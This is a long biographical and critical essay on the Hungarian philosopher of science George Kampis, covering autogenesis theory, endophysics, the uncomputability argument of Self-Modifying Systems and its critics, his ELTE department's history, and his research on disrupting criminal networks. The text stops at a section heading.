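# George Kampis: the career and work of a Hungarian philosopher of science

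## How did George Kampis come to the philosophy of science?

George Kampis (in Hungarian, Kampis György), born in Budapest on 2 June 1958, is a Hungarian philosopher of science who has also worked in theoretical biology, cognitive science and computer simulation. He is a professor at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest and became the founding head of its Department of History and Philosophy of Science in 1994. Since 2012 he has also worked part-time at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In his main book, *Self-Modifying Systems* (1991), he argues that some natural systems, especially living ones, change in ways that go beyond ordinary computation.

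The philosophy of science deals with how the sciences explain things, including what counts as a cause and what a model leaves out. Kampis came to it through engineering and theoretical biology. On his homepage, *George Kampis*, he calls himself a "recycled engineer turned theoretical biologist, turned philosopher of science turned computational scientist". He adds that these fields are less diverse than they look, because complexity, evolution, self-organization and causality connect them. The order he gives is right, but the stages overlap considerably. He published on circuit design and on the brain in the same year, and he had built a computer model of evolution before he had a post in philosophy.

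### From circuit design to animal behaviour

Kampis graduated from the Technical University of Budapest in 1981. *Curriculum Vitae* (Kampis, 2011) lists his degree as an M.Sc. in technical physics, while a 2006 profile on the news site Origo gives his faculty as Electrical Engineering. Both may be correct, since the first is a subject and the second a faculty.

After graduating, he worked briefly at KFKI, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' main institute for physics. His first publications date from these years. Kampis (2010), in *List of Publications*, records three engineering papers from 1982 and 1983, all with several co-authors, on software for designing integrated circuits. One concerns gate arrays, chips on which the manufacturer lays down the transistors in advance and leaves only the wiring to the customer. The fourth publication from this period, a 1983 essay he wrote alone in the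 Hungarian physics review *Fizikai Szemle*, is instead about algorithms, brain function and evolution. In the same year he joined ELTE's Department of Ethology (the study of animal behaviour) and stayed until 1994.

He took his first doctorate, in theoretical biology, while he worked there. Hungary's Academy of Sciences then awarded the country's two research degrees above the university diploma, the Candidate of Science (C.Sc.), which Hungarian scholars usually translate as a PhD, and the higher Doctor of Science (D.Sc.). The Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), where Kampis later held a fellowship, therefore lists his first doctorate as "Ph.D (C.Sc)". Kampis dates it to 1987 in his CV and Origo to 1988. His publication list has his candidate's dissertation, on the systems modelling of evolution, under 1987, which slightly favours the earlier date, although Kampis is the source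 of both the CV and the list. He may have submitted in one year and received the degree in the next. His D.Sc., in philosophy of science, followed in 1995, so ELTE's *George Kampis* page describes him as holding "a PhD in biology and a DSc in philosophy".

### Csányi and the theory of autogenesis

Vilmos Csányi, the head of the ethology department, was born in 1935. He trained as a research chemist and taught biochemistry at Budapest's medical university before becoming a professor at ELTE in 1973. There he organised a behaviour genetics laboratory, which grew into the Department of Ethology, and he ran the department until 2000. The department studied fish behaviour, so an engineer interested in algorithms and evolution was an unusual recruit, but Csányi's interests had become more general by then.

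In his memoir *Kíváncsiságom története* ("The Story of My Curiosity"), Csányi (2021) explains why the standard theory of evolution dissatisfied him. Population genetics can calculate how gene frequencies shift when the conditions of selection change, but it treats those conditions as given. Yet most of a species' environment consists of other species, which are also evolving. Each adaptation changes the conditions for other species, so evolution largely drives itself. Csányi wanted a theory of this whole feedback system. He looked for it in general systems theory, a field founded by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy that studies how wholes such as cells or societies arise from interacting components.

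Csányi and Kampis published the result as "Autogenesis: The Evolution of Replicative Systems" in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 1985, a year after a Hungarian paper on the same theory. Its central idea is copying, and natural selection is secondary. Kampis and Csányi (1987), in *A Computer Model of Autogenesis*, define replication as "an imperfect copying of a functional information, directed by the same information". By this definition, what replicates is the information that keeps a system working, whether a gene or something else carries it.

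Csányi distinguishes two forms of copying. In spatial replication one system becomes two, as when a cell copies its contents and divides. In temporal replication a single system rebuilds its components over a certain period, in the same kinds and arrangement as before. Temporal replication is the new idea, and most of the theory's scope depends on it.

How can a network of components copy itself when none of its parts can? Suppose that in some chemical mixture molecule A helps B to form, B helps C, and C helps A. No molecule here makes a copy of itself. But molecules break down all the time, and as they do the ring goes on producing replacements for all three, so the ring as a whole renews itself. On Csányi's account this is how things develop from there:

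1. Energy flows through a mixture whose components form and decay. Some of them influence the formation of others, and the amount of information that takes part in copying grows.
2. Structures that depend on one another begin to replicate in step.
3. These coordinated groups close themselves off to some degree and become compartments. A compartment behaves as a unit.
4. The compartments are now the components of a higher level, where new cycles of copying start. Molecules give rise to cells in this way, and species to an organised biosphere.
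5. The whole system copies itself through time more and more exactly. In the end state the copy is identical, and it stays so for as long as outside conditions do not change.

Selection still occurs along the way. Csányi describes it as the case where the copies fail to represent the originals in equal proportions.

The theory gives a different account of what was evolving when life began. Many models start from the first primitive cells and treat them as small Darwinian individuals with lines of descent. Csányi objects that there is no reason to think those cells were closed enough for that. Large molecules probably moved freely between them, and a molecule need not have done its work where it formed. The primordial soup may therefore have evolved as a whole, as a chemical system that perhaps covered the planet. Separate individuals were a later product of evolution, and individuality comes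 in degrees. This is a good objection to one assumption in those models, but it leaves open which molecules formed the first self-renewing network and how likely such a network was.

Csányi uses temporal replication to explain how a society can evolve even though it exists in only one copy, as do the biosphere and a person's mind. The classical view requires a population to contain many variants at once before selection can work on it, but Csányi argues that the variants can follow one another in time. A society's components come and go and themselves evolve, and the society changes with them while keeping its identity. He criticizes Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, for saying that memes evolve but not that the personality they make up does too. Kampis and Csányi developed the application to societies further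 in papers of 1987 and 1992.

One may doubt how much this explains. Biologists, historians and economists already agree that societies persist while their parts are replaced, and calling that replication does not by itself let us predict anything about a given society. The theory does predict an end state, but only if outside conditions stay constant, which they never do over geological time. Kampis and Csányi built their 1987 computer model to display the phases that the theory predicts and to clarify its concepts. Such a model can show that the theory is consistent, but not that cells or societies arose in this way.

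Csányi recalls that Hungarian biologists took offence at the theory but offered no substantive counter-arguments. At a Dahlem conference in Berlin, he explained the whole theory to John Maynard Smith, then a leading figure in evolutionary biology. Maynard Smith said that he could not immediately think of an objection, but that biologists would never read an entire theory and think it through. He advised Csányi to break it into parts and fight for them in journals for fifteen or twenty years. Csányi declined because he did not want to become the slave of a theory. This is Csányi's own account, and Maynard Smith's lack of an immediate objection does not amount to agreement. Still, Maynard Smith got Csányi a place in the conference volume and co-edited the 1990 book in which Kampis and Csányi published a chapter on the units of evolution.

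### Kampis's share

It is hard to say which parts of autogenesis are Kampis's. In the memoir, Csányi describes the general theory and the idea of variation in time as his own, and thanks Kampis for a great deal of help in working the theory out. But in 1987 the two presented autogenesis as a theory they had developed together. The publication list suggests that Kampis took on the formal side. He wrote the appendix on the formal approach to autogenesis for both editions of Csányi's book on the theory, Hungarian (1988) and English (1989). A Hungarian paper he published alone in 1987 already has "component-systems" in its title. The term refers to systems whose parts act on one another to build new kinds of parts, and it became central to his own book in 1991.

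Csányi does credit one part of the theory to them both, and it is the part that matters most for what Kampis did next. They proposed that the novelty in evolution comes from the hidden properties of components. At any moment an organisation uses only some of its components' properties. The others exist but play no role. Following the philosopher Mario Bunge, Csányi holds that their variety is inexhaustible, even in the atoms of the chemical elements. When the organisation changes or a new component appears, some of these properties start to matter, and that changes the organisation again.

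This is difficult to reconcile with the end state. If the supply of hidden properties is inexhaustible, it is hard to see why a system should ever settle into copying itself without change. Csányi kept the end state and even took it to be the direction of all evolution. Kampis seems to have taken the opposite view. In *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, a paper from the early 1990s, he asks why evolution does not stop once the necessary adaptations have taken place, and where the new information comes from. He answers that evolution is a productive process that "needs an open universe", in which new forms set new conditions for whatever evolves after them.

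Whether a model can contain something really new is hardly a question for an ethology laboratory any more. Answering it requires saying what a model is and what it fixes in advance, and the titles of Kampis's papers turn towards these matters from 1987 on. Two papers on problems of system descriptions came first, followed in 1988 by one on the modelling relation and another on systems and Turing machines (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer). He received the Hungarian Biological Society's Ervin Bauer Prize in 1986 and a prize of the Academy's research groups in 1991.

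### Tübingen and the view from inside

Kampis won a research fellowship in the 1988 programme of the Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign scholars to Germany, and began it at the University of Tübingen on 1 April 1989. His hosts were Dezső Varjú, who held the chair of biocybernetics (the study of control and information processing in organisms), and Otto Rössler (1940–2026), a biochemist and chaos theorist at the institute for physical and theoretical chemistry. The Rössler attractor, a standard example of chaotic motion, is named after him. Of the two hosts, only Rössler has surviving joint work with Kampis.

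Rössler was then developing endophysics, or physics from within, a name the American physicist David Finkelstein had suggested to him in a letter. Endophysics starts from the fact that physicists describe the world as though they stood outside it, although they are part of it. In Ars Electronica's *Introduction to the Symposium*, Rössler argues that only someone outside a nontrivial universe can describe it completely, for instance someone who has that universe in a computer, and that different laws generally hold for an observer inside it. He counts Gödel's proof as the first example in mathematics. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that nobody can prove by the system's own rules.

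Chaos is the physical example. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion ruins the forecast after about 33 steps. Someone who runs this rule on a computer can enter the same starting number again and get the same sequence, but an observer inside a world that follows such a rule has to measure the starting number with instruments from that world, and never gets it exactly. Rössler (1992), in *Chaos and Endophysics*, concludes that even a classical future is unpredictable from the inside if the motion is chaotic, and that only someone who has the chaotic system in a computer can predict it. We cannot step outside our own world to view it from there, but Rössler saw one limited way around this, which was to build model worlds with an explicit observer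 inside and compare what that observer finds with what the modeller knows.

In 1990, Kampis and Rössler published "How Many 'Gods' Do We Need?" in the proceedings of a cybernetics conference. Its subtitle ends with the words "Universal Libraries". A universal library is an imagined complete list of every component a system could ever produce, such as all possible genomes. The subtitle associates such a list with the outside view and contrasts it with material structures that create themselves from within.

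The collaboration continued at the 1992 Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Austria, where Rössler chaired the contributions on endophysics and Kampis curated them (Ars Electronica, *Festival-Program 1992*, 1992). Kampis then edited the volume *Endophysics* (1993) with Peter Weibel, who had written on the subject with Rössler for the festival.

His own text for the festival, *The Internal Origin of Complexity in Evolution*, shows how far he had moved from his host. It starts from what he considers a common mistake, the belief that whatever appears must have come from a stock of things that already existed. Formal models encourage this belief because the modeller supplies everything in them from outside at the start. In nature the context can change, and then old material carries new information. His example is a tape recorder that stores its recording as knots in the tape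 instead of magnetised patches. A list of the tape's magnetic states would not include the knots. Kampis writes that from inside a process one can observe and act upon only what has already come about, and he wants scientists to give up "the principle of omniscience".

Rössler thinks the outside view exists but is beyond our reach, though a computer gives us a small version of it. Kampis attributes the idea of a complete outside view to our habit of projecting our models onto reality. His claim is much stronger, and the limits on what an inside observer can know do not prove it, since Rössler's chaotic world is perfectly determinate for anyone who has the program. Kampis needed a separate argument that no complete list of possibilities exists, and he makes it in the 1991 book.

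He remained on the staff of the ethology department throughout this period, and at least one paper gives his address as both ethology in Budapest and theoretical chemistry in Tübingen. He had also begun to write for philosophers. In 1990 the Hungarian philosophical review *Magyar Filozófiai Szemle* printed his article on the Eleatics, the ancient Greek school that denied the reality of change, and in 1993 he published a booklet on Zeno, the most famous Eleatic after Parmenides. The following year he left ethology to head ELTE's new department of history and philosophy of science.

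## What does Self-Modifying Systems argue, and does the argument hold?

Kampis's case against complete lists of possibilities takes up much of *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991), a book about systems that generate information by modifying themselves. He concludes that organisms and minds do this in ways that no computer program can match. He has good reasons for thinking that nobody can name all the relevant properties of a living system in advance, but his support for the further claim that no program could reproduce the system's behaviour is much weaker.

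### Mechanisms and component-systems

To model a pendulum, a physicist chooses two quantities, its angle and its speed. Every pair of values is a possible state, and together these pairs make up the model's state space. The laws of motion determine how the pendulum moves from one state to the next. It may reach a state it has never been in before, but that state was in the space from the start. Kampis calls systems of this kind mechanisms and regards what they do as computation.

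He contrasts them with component-systems, such as a soup of organic molecules that react to form new molecules. These construct things. His definition has three parts:

1. The system has a finite stock of permanent building blocks that nothing can divide.
2. A composition rule, explicit or implicit, determines which components the blocks can form, and their variety has no limit.
3. The system's own processes put the components together and take them apart, and every component that the rule admits can really arise.

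Kampis asks the reader to imagine Lego structures that can act on other Lego structures and so build new ones. Such a system is awkward to model. A chemist normally gives each substance a variable for its amount, which is zero when the substance is absent. Rössler had pointed out that a substance nobody has yet produced is a different case, because there is no amount of it at all, and he called this a "privileged zero". Kampis takes this to mean that a component-system changes its own list of variables as it runs, whereas a mechanism changes only the values of its variables.

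In his later paper on computability and self-amendment, Kampis discusses programs that rewrite themselves. A program in LISP, a language that treats program text as data, can alter its own instructions while it runs, but the interpreter that translates those instructions for the machine stays the same. Someone could write a language that also alters its interpreter, and then the operating system, but the processor chip would still be unchanged. Kampis concludes that complete self-modification is impossible as long as software and hardware are separate.

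His model for the complete kind is Nomic, a game devised by the philosopher Peter Suber. Each move is an attempt to change a rule, and players can also change the rules about changing rules. They start with 29 rules and may end up with none of them, or with the rules of Monopoly. But a component-system has no players to make the changes. Its "rules" are molecules, which react and make new molecules.

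### The Main Theorem and a two-letter example

In *Self-Generating Systems*, a chapter of *Chaotic Logic*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (1994) quotes what Kampis calls his Main Theorem. According to the theorem, nobody can know the names of a component-system's components, or what those names mean, before the system produces the components. The system's behaviour is "fully uncomputable and unpredictable" because the new observables, or measurable properties, differ from the earlier ones.

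Calling a process "uncomputable" is a strong claim. A process is Turing-computable if an ordinary program can work it out step by step, given enough time and memory, even if the calculation would take a trillion years.

A simple example suggests that the theorem does not follow from the definition. Suppose there are two building blocks, A and B, and every string of As and Bs is a component. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten letters, and a program can list them instantly. Now suppose that two strings join end to end when they meet, and that strings can also break apart. AB and BA make ABBA, for example, and any string can be built from single letters. This system meets all three conditions of the definition. Yet if we fix the order in which strings meet and break, a program can follow the system exactly for as long as we like. It can do so even if each product differs from all the earlier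 ones, just as a program that counts prints a new number every time.

One can object that this leaves out most of what real molecules do. A fuller model would record what each string does to each other string. For strings of up to ten letters, that table would have about 4.2 million entries (2,046 × 2,046), which a laptop can hold. But in Kampis's view, no such table fixes in advance which properties will matter. Suppose some long strings fold up, stick to the wall of the vessel and protect it from acid. The table has no entry for stickiness or for acid. The modeller can add both, but only after finding out that they matter.

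So the theorem also depends on the premise that nobody can encode the new observables beforehand. This premise does not follow from the definition, and Kampis has to argue for it separately.

### The universal library

He does so to answer an objection he expected, that all possible components could be treated as one enormous, mostly empty state space because new components form by fixed laws of combination. Evolution would then fill in places that existed all along. This is the universal library that he and Rössler had written about in 1990. Cliff Joslyn (1996), a NASA researcher who reviewed *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* for the *International Journal of General Systems*, notes that much research on simulated evolution takes this approach.

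Kampis replies that the library is bound to be incomplete. "Every action, physical or logical, brings forward new potentialities as a side product," he writes. When two building blocks combine, they have the properties we foresaw and others we didn't. The library might therefore list every possible structure and still leave out much of what the structures can do.

His biological model for this is the "shifting reading frame". Cells read the letters of a gene in groups of three, so the result depends on where the reading starts. The sequence ATGGCAT gives ATG and GCA if reading starts at the first letter, but TGG and CAT if it starts at the second, and these stand for different amino acids. Some viruses use the same stretch of DNA for more than one protein in this way, and chemical signals in the infected cell control which protein the cell makes. Kampis generalises that any molecule may do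 something different in a new chemical environment, and that each new product changes the environment for the other molecules. In a Turing machine, by contrast, the reading frame is the code that connects the head with the marks on the tape, and it never changes because it is part of the machine's design.

An obvious reply to Kampis is that a bigger machine could include many reading frames and a rule for switching between them. He accepts that this is possible for any set of frames we name, but argues that an algorithm's set is bounded, while a self-modifying system's is unbounded because one more reaction always adds another frame.

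Kampis needs to show that no rule generates all the reading frames, and having endlessly many of them does not show this. There are also endlessly many whole numbers, yet a very short program generates them all. He assumes the missing premise when he asks readers to agree that the context is "never finitely definable, because it just slips out of hand".

The DNA example does not help him much either. Cells read DNA three bases at a time, so a double strand has only six reading frames in the strict sense. Kampis reaches an unlimited number by counting every chemical environment as a frame. The number of environments may well be unlimited, but if the laws of chemistry determine what a molecule does in each one, those laws are the rule that generates the frames.

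He could escape this if matter had an inexhaustible supply of hidden properties, as he and Csányi believed, because no finite set of laws would then cover them all. Present physics gives little reason to believe this, since it describes every electron by the same few quantities. A simulation that gets the particles right can also get the behaviour right, even if its description leaves out what it is for something to be food or a signal. The Main Theorem survives only as a claim about description, namely that a modeller who picks out the important properties of an evolving system today will probably miss some that become important later.

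That is useful advice for anyone who models evolution, but Kampis also makes a stronger claim in the book, that information about the future "does not exist in any form". Even if no modeller can list a system's future properties, something in the present could still determine them.

### Joslyn's practical argument

Joslyn calls the book a "fundamentally correct critique" of modern science, but he finds Kampis's replies to the library objection less clear than they should be. Joslyn would grant that the library is conceivable but argue that nobody could ever build it. The sizes involved support his argument. With strings of up to 100 letters instead of ten, the two-letter example has about 2.5 × 10^30 components, and the table of what each does to each has about 6 × 10^60 entries, more than the number of atoms in the solar system. Genes are often more than a thousand letters long and use four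 letters instead of two.

Joslyn also adopts Kampis's point that describing a component takes about as much information as making it, so a model saves no work. We have to let the system run and see what it does. Once we have seen one thing lead to another, we can record it, but we could not have derived it. Joslyn therefore regards component-systems as causal, since the same conditions always give the same result, but not as deterministic, a word he uses for what we can know.

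This argument is better than Kampis's, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Nobody will ever survey the whole library, but a simulation only has to work out what two strings do when they meet, and a soup that holds a thousand strings at one time has just a million ordered pairs. A process with no shortcut can still be computable, because running a program step by step is computing. Joslyn nevertheless concludes that these systems violate the Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any definite step-by-step procedure. The thesis allows the machine unlimited time and memory, so a practical limit cannot refute it.

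According to Joslyn's review, Kampis proposes to borrow from constructivism, a school in mathematics that recognises only objects one can build. The modeller would write down each state as it occurs and collect the states into a set only at the end, instead of starting with a set of all states. This keeps the modeller from claiming too much, but Kampis accepts that the resulting description predicts nothing. Joslyn finds him "somewhat less clear" about how science can go forward from there.

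### Goertzel's robot with errors

Goertzel thinks the book is outstanding except for one sizeable flaw, the lack of an adequate formal definition of a component-system. The complaint is justified, because Kampis's definition allows the composition rule to be implicit. It therefore covers both the joining of strings, which a program can do, and systems whose admissible components no program could list.

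Kampis's excuse was that he thought mathematical logic forbids the functions he needed. If components make components, the functions that describe them must take functions of their own kind, even themselves, as inputs. But Goertzel points out that two hundred pages later Kampis himself cites a 1968 proof that one can consistently allow such functions. Goertzel prefers the logician Peter Aczel's theory of hypersets, which are sets that may contain themselves. Aczel showed that his theory is consistent if ordinary set theory is.

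Goertzel uses these tools to define his own "self-generating systems". In each round the components act on one another, a second rule transforms the results, perhaps with random changes, and the new collection goes into the next round. In one small example, *f* turns itself into *g* and turns *g* into *f*, while *g* leaves itself unchanged and turns *f* into *h*. Starting from *f* and *g*, the first round produces *h*, and after that the collection stays the same. The mathematics is sound, and the example also illustrates what bothered Kampis, because *h* is new to the collection but was in the rules from the beginning.

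Goertzel takes the Main Theorem to depend on the third part of the definition. If no program can list the admissible components, but the system can reach every one of them, then no program can describe the system, because it would have to list those components. The reasoning is valid, but Kampis probably meant something else. A program can list all Lego structures, and all strings of molecular building blocks too. Goertzel says that a deterministic program would build only some of the Lego structures, but the joining strings show that a program can reach every structure on such a list. And when Kampis defends his theorem against the universal library, he appeals to properties that the library leaves out, not to missing structures.

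Goertzel then adds chance. Kampis had compared a component-system to a computer that rewires itself, but rejected the comparison with industrial robots because a robot's software is complete from the start. In a component-system, he says, the algorithm "is nowhere stored completely". Goertzel asks us to imagine a robot that rebuilds itself but whose arms sometimes slip. The errors accumulate, and no program can predict what the robot will be in fifty years. Every possible structure now has some chance of appearing, however small, so a computer with random errors can realise a component-system. Goertzel also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in 1985 that a quantum computer could simulate any quantum system as closely as one likes but could compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. If so, soups and brains are not fundamentally uncomputable.

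Kampis can reply to the robot example that the errors select from structures a programmer could have listed, and that they give the model no new property. Besides, Joslyn reports that Kampis does not think component-systems behave randomly.

Kampis has a harder problem, however, if chance is excluded. He holds that complexity can really increase in component-systems, while in formal systems it only changes form, from a long description into a long calculation or back. Information theory supports something close to his claim about formal systems. The output of a deterministic program after *n* steps can be specified by giving the program, its starting data and the number *n*, so its shortest description can hardly be longer than those together. But the same limit holds for a molecular soup if it is deterministic and follows computable laws. Complexity of this kind can grow there only if chance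 plays a part, as Goertzel says, or if the laws of nature are themselves uncomputable. Goertzel's appeal to physics is therefore a stronger objection than his robot, and the reading-frame argument does not answer it.

Later authors have not taken the question much further. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010), on computing modelled on organisms that continually produce their own parts, calls the uncomputability of component-systems a controversial claim and describes Goertzel's systems as an explicitly computable analogue. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) agrees with Kampis that conventional formalisms struggle with systems that modify themselves. But it lists genetic programming and self-modifying algorithms, which run on ordinary computers, among the promising ways forward.

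### Artificial life and machine creativity

If Kampis is right, much of artificial life rests on a mistake. On his view, what looks new in a simulated ecosystem was already implicit in its code and starting data, just as the irregular sequence from Rössler's chaotic rule comes from the digits of the starting number. Joslyn thinks this destroys the ideas of "computational emergence" and self-reproduction inside a program. Kampis and Csányi had attacked the machine metaphor for life in a 1991 paper, "Life, Self-Reproduction and Information". Reproduction illustrates the definitional problem well, because defining A as the thing that produces A tells us nothing. Kampis's solution is to put the steps in time, so that A first produces B and we afterwards find that B is the same as A.

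He took the question to artificial-life researchers at their 1995 European conference. In *The Inside and Outside Views of Life*, he argues that one cannot define biological reality without an observer located in time, and he asks in what sense computer models are suitable for studying life. The year before, in *Biological Evolution as a Process Viewed Internally*, he had assigned the equations of dynamics to the outside view and argued that observing a process requires an inside one. A program also belongs to the outside view, because its author determines what can happen before it runs. This limits what a simulation can show about where new properties come from. It can still show how known properties interact, and Kampis later built simulations of evolution himself.

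Kampis applies the same reasoning to AI. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Kampis finds this part of Searle's argument sound and attributes the lack of meaning to the fixed reading frame. He thinks a system that could shift its own frames might generate meanings, though he calls this speculative and says it may be very far off. His objection is therefore to programs, and he leaves open the possibility of an artificial system, perhaps a chemical one, that rebuilds its own hardware. His view also commits him to saying that a program never creates anything that was not already in it. Goertzel calls this an "overly mystical notion of creativity" and compares it to saying that theorems are never original because the axioms already contain them.

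That comparison became practical in 2026, when AI systems produced mathematical proofs of their own. The proofs do not refute Kampis, because a proof follows from axioms and rules of inference that were settled before the search began. But by the same standard, proofs by human mathematicians are not new either.

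## What did he build at Eötvös Loránd University, and where else did he work?

The Department of History and Philosophy of Science had a predecessor in ELTE's Faculty of Science, a philosophy department where László Székely taught as a guest from 1990. In his CV, *Rövid tudományos életrajz. Válogatott publikációk* (2017), Székely treats the two as one department that changed its name. According to Eötvös Loránd University's *About the department*, it took its "present form" as an independent unit in 1994, partly because the university wanted a research group in the history, philosophy and foundations of science. Kampis headed it from the start.

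### The department and its two closures

The department offered 30 to 40 one-semester lecture courses to students of science, mathematics or computer science, and about 2,000 students enrolled each term. Five tenured teachers and one permanent guest lecturer ran the courses with more than ten temporary staff, and they also supervised six to eight doctoral students. In one term Kampis taught philosophy of science and an introduction to cognitive science.

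Most of the department's research was outside his fields. In *A tudomány- technikatörténet 30 éve*, an overview for the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, Zemplén and Láng single out logic and the philosophy of physics. The department's best-known members, Miklós Rédei and László E. Szabó, both worked on the foundations of physics. Eötvös Loránd University's *Staff & Faculty* page lists guest lecturers on three-year distinguished professorships, among them the mathematician István Németi and the biophysicist Péter Érdi.

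In 2005 the department nearly closed. The government had given university teachers a 7.5% pay rise from 1 January without fully funding it. Burgermeister reported in *Hungarian scientists face sack* that the universities had to find an extra 4 billion forints (about $20 million) and might cut 2,318 jobs, 518 of them academic. ELTE's science faculty, already in financial trouble, proposed to dissolve Kampis's department and dismiss everyone in it.

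Balázs Gyenis, a former student of the department who was then a doctoral student in Pittsburgh, organised the protest. In *statement against dissolving the HPS department at Eotvos University, Budapest*, Gyenis (2005) argued that the closure would lose money. By his figures, the department's teaching brought the university about 70 million forints, while its salaries came to about 37 million. These figures leave out the costs of rooms and administration, so the real surplus was smaller, but the gap is wide enough to make his argument plausible.

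On Monday 4 April the University Council discussed abolishing the department without the faculty's consent, but reached no conclusion. Two days later the faculty's own council voted 30 to 3 to keep it. Eötvös Loránd University's *Chairman's Statement* (2005) records that by then more than 500 foreign colleagues and 1,100 students had signed petitions, and the physicist Roger Penrose had spoken up for the department. The University Council then backed the department by 33 votes to none and gave the faculty 48 hours to find money for the salaries.

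The faculty had already put the department's salaries on its list of savings, so even after the votes were won, keeping these people meant cutting others. It found most of the money by cutting non-teaching staff. In Eötvös Loránd University's *Chairman's Statement II* (2005), Kampis called the outcome "a fairy tale of earthly resurrection". Six people stayed and three left, though two of those three went on teaching at other faculties.

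In the protest letters Gyenis collected in *Válogatás az ügyben született tiltakozásokból és levelekből*, philosophers from Pittsburgh, Oxford and Utrecht praise Rédei and Szabó by name. Few mention Kampis except as the person to congratulate afterwards. The rescue saved the department, but it did not keep Rédei and Szabó, on whom much of its reputation rested. The later staff list shows both as past members, with Rédei at the London School of Economics and Szabó at ELTE's Faculty of Humanities.

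ELTE discontinued the department in 2016. Kampis gives no reason on his homepage, and neither do Zemplén and Láng, who say only that in the 2010s the field in Hungary was scattered among committees and research groups. The field's only doctoral school in Hungary, at the Budapest University of Technology, closed in 2018. Given the events of 2005, lack of money seems the most likely reason ELTE discontinued the department, but nobody has documented it.

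### Degrees and the date of his professorship

Kampis received his D.Sc. in 1995, a year after he became head. In 2004 he completed his habilitation, the further qualification normally needed for a full professorship in Hungary. He lists its subject in his CV as theoretical biology, but he gave a habilitation lecture on a philosophical topic, imitation and how we attribute beliefs and intentions to others. His invitation, *Meghivo*, is dated Monday 22 November without a year, but that day and date fit 2004.

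Kampis's CV of March 2011 dates his full professorship to 2006, while a later teaching profile gives 2016. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the Academy's monthly journal lists him as an associate professor in March 2002, in an issue he guest-edited (Magyar Tudomány, 2002), and as a full professor in December 2008 (Magyar Tudomány, 2008). The later date may come from confusing the promotion with his change of department in 2016.

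### The Budapest Semester and his students

In 2003 Kampis became founding director of the Budapest Semester in Cognitive Science, which outlasted its host department. University of Cincinnati's *Students* (2004) describes it as a non-degree programme for undergraduates from around the world. Students spend an autumn in Budapest and earn credits towards their degrees at home. According to Logic List's *Budapest Semester in Cognitive Science, Budapest (Hungary)*, they can take courses in neuroscience, psychology, philosophy, linguistics, biology and computer science, learn Hungarian, and do their own research project.

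The programme also brought foreign philosophers to Budapest. In one announcement, Kampis said that John Bickle, Carl Craver and Colin Allen, all working in the United States, would each teach for a week, and he invited people outside the programme to meet them. In *budapest semester in cognitive science*, Chemero (2012), who was the programme's US director, names the same three among its regular participants.

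According to Abroad101's *Study Abroad with Hungarian Cognitive Science Association*, the programme was run by that association, which Kampis chaired in 2006, and a company in Kalamazoo, Michigan. They had a contract to use ELTE's name and rooms, while Kampis's department supervised the teaching. This arrangement probably helped the programme survive the department's end. It was still recruiting for autumn 2020, according to BSCS-US's *study abroad programs in Budapest*, and a summer programme in neuroscience at Budapest's medical university had joined it.

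Kampis names seven past doctoral students in his CV. The best known is Bence Nanay, a philosopher who works on perception. According to the CV, Nanay earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and Márk Jelasity, a computer scientist, earned his at Amsterdam, so Kampis presumably supervised them earlier and not through to those degrees. László Gulyás, also a computer scientist, later taught in the department and became Kampis's main partner in simulation research. The other four are Katalin Mund, a sociologist of knowledge and religion; Sándor Soós, who worked on the philosophy of biology; Péter Fazekas, a cognitive scientist; and Richárd Szabó, who simulated autonomous robots.

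### Posts abroad

The 2011 CV covers his visiting posts up to 2009. NIAS and the later teaching profile supply the last two.

| Years | Institution | Post | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Fujitsu Associate Professor of Complex Systems | 12 months |
| 2004 | University of Vienna, history and philosophy of science | Guest professor | One semester |
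| 2004 | Hokkaido University, Sapporo, mathematics | Guest professor | Two weeks |
| 2007 | East Tennessee State University | Basler Chair of Excellence | One semester |
| 2009 | Indiana University, Bloomington | Fulbright Research Fellow | Six months |
| 2014 | Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) | Fellow | Five months |
| 2014–20 | ITMO University, St Petersburg | Visiting professor, doctoral programme in computer science | Six years, presumably part-time |

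Only the Vienna post was in his own department's subject. The others with a stated field were in complex systems, mathematics or computing, while he remained a philosopher of science in Budapest. In Tennessee he taught a course on the biology of consciousness and co-taught two others, on complex biological systems and great ideas in science. From 2006 he was also a fellow of Collegium Budapest, an institute for advanced study.

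From February to June 2014, Kampis worked at NIAS on "dark", or criminal, networks. NIAS describes his research question as how to inflict the most damage, "appropriately measured", on such a network by removing selected members.

A simple approach is to arrest whoever has the most contacts. Kampis proposed also considering the work the network does. Criminal goods pass through a chain of steps, and each step needs someone in a particular role. A mathematical model can represent this by giving each member a colour that stands for a role, much as an ecologist sorts species by their place in a food chain.

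In a hypothetical drug ring of 17 people, one supplier sells to one chemist, the chemist sells to three couriers, and each courier serves four dealers of his own. That makes twelve routes from the supplier to a dealer. A courier has five contacts, more than anyone else, but arresting one closes only four routes. The supplier has one contact, the same as a dealer, so he looks equally unimportant on a map that shows only who knows whom. But arresting him closes all twelve routes, while arresting a dealer closes one.

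The best target then depends on how one measures damage. If the police want to stop the members from warning one another, removing the supplier would do little, because the other 16 could still pass messages among themselves. The chemist is the best target by this measure, because removing him would split the ring into three groups of five and cut the supplier off from all of them.

Real networks are harder because a ring can find another supplier and the steps may not follow a fixed order. Kampis's project dealt with "stochastic" workflows, in which chance affects who does what next. Its example was the editing of Wikipedia, where many people might make the next change to an article. In such workflows, one has to estimate how likely each route is instead of counting routes. The method also requires knowing who plays which role, which the police often don't. Before the fellowship began, Kampis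 had published a paper with Gulyás and three others on ranking the members of crime networks by their place in a workflow.

### Edited books and the textbook

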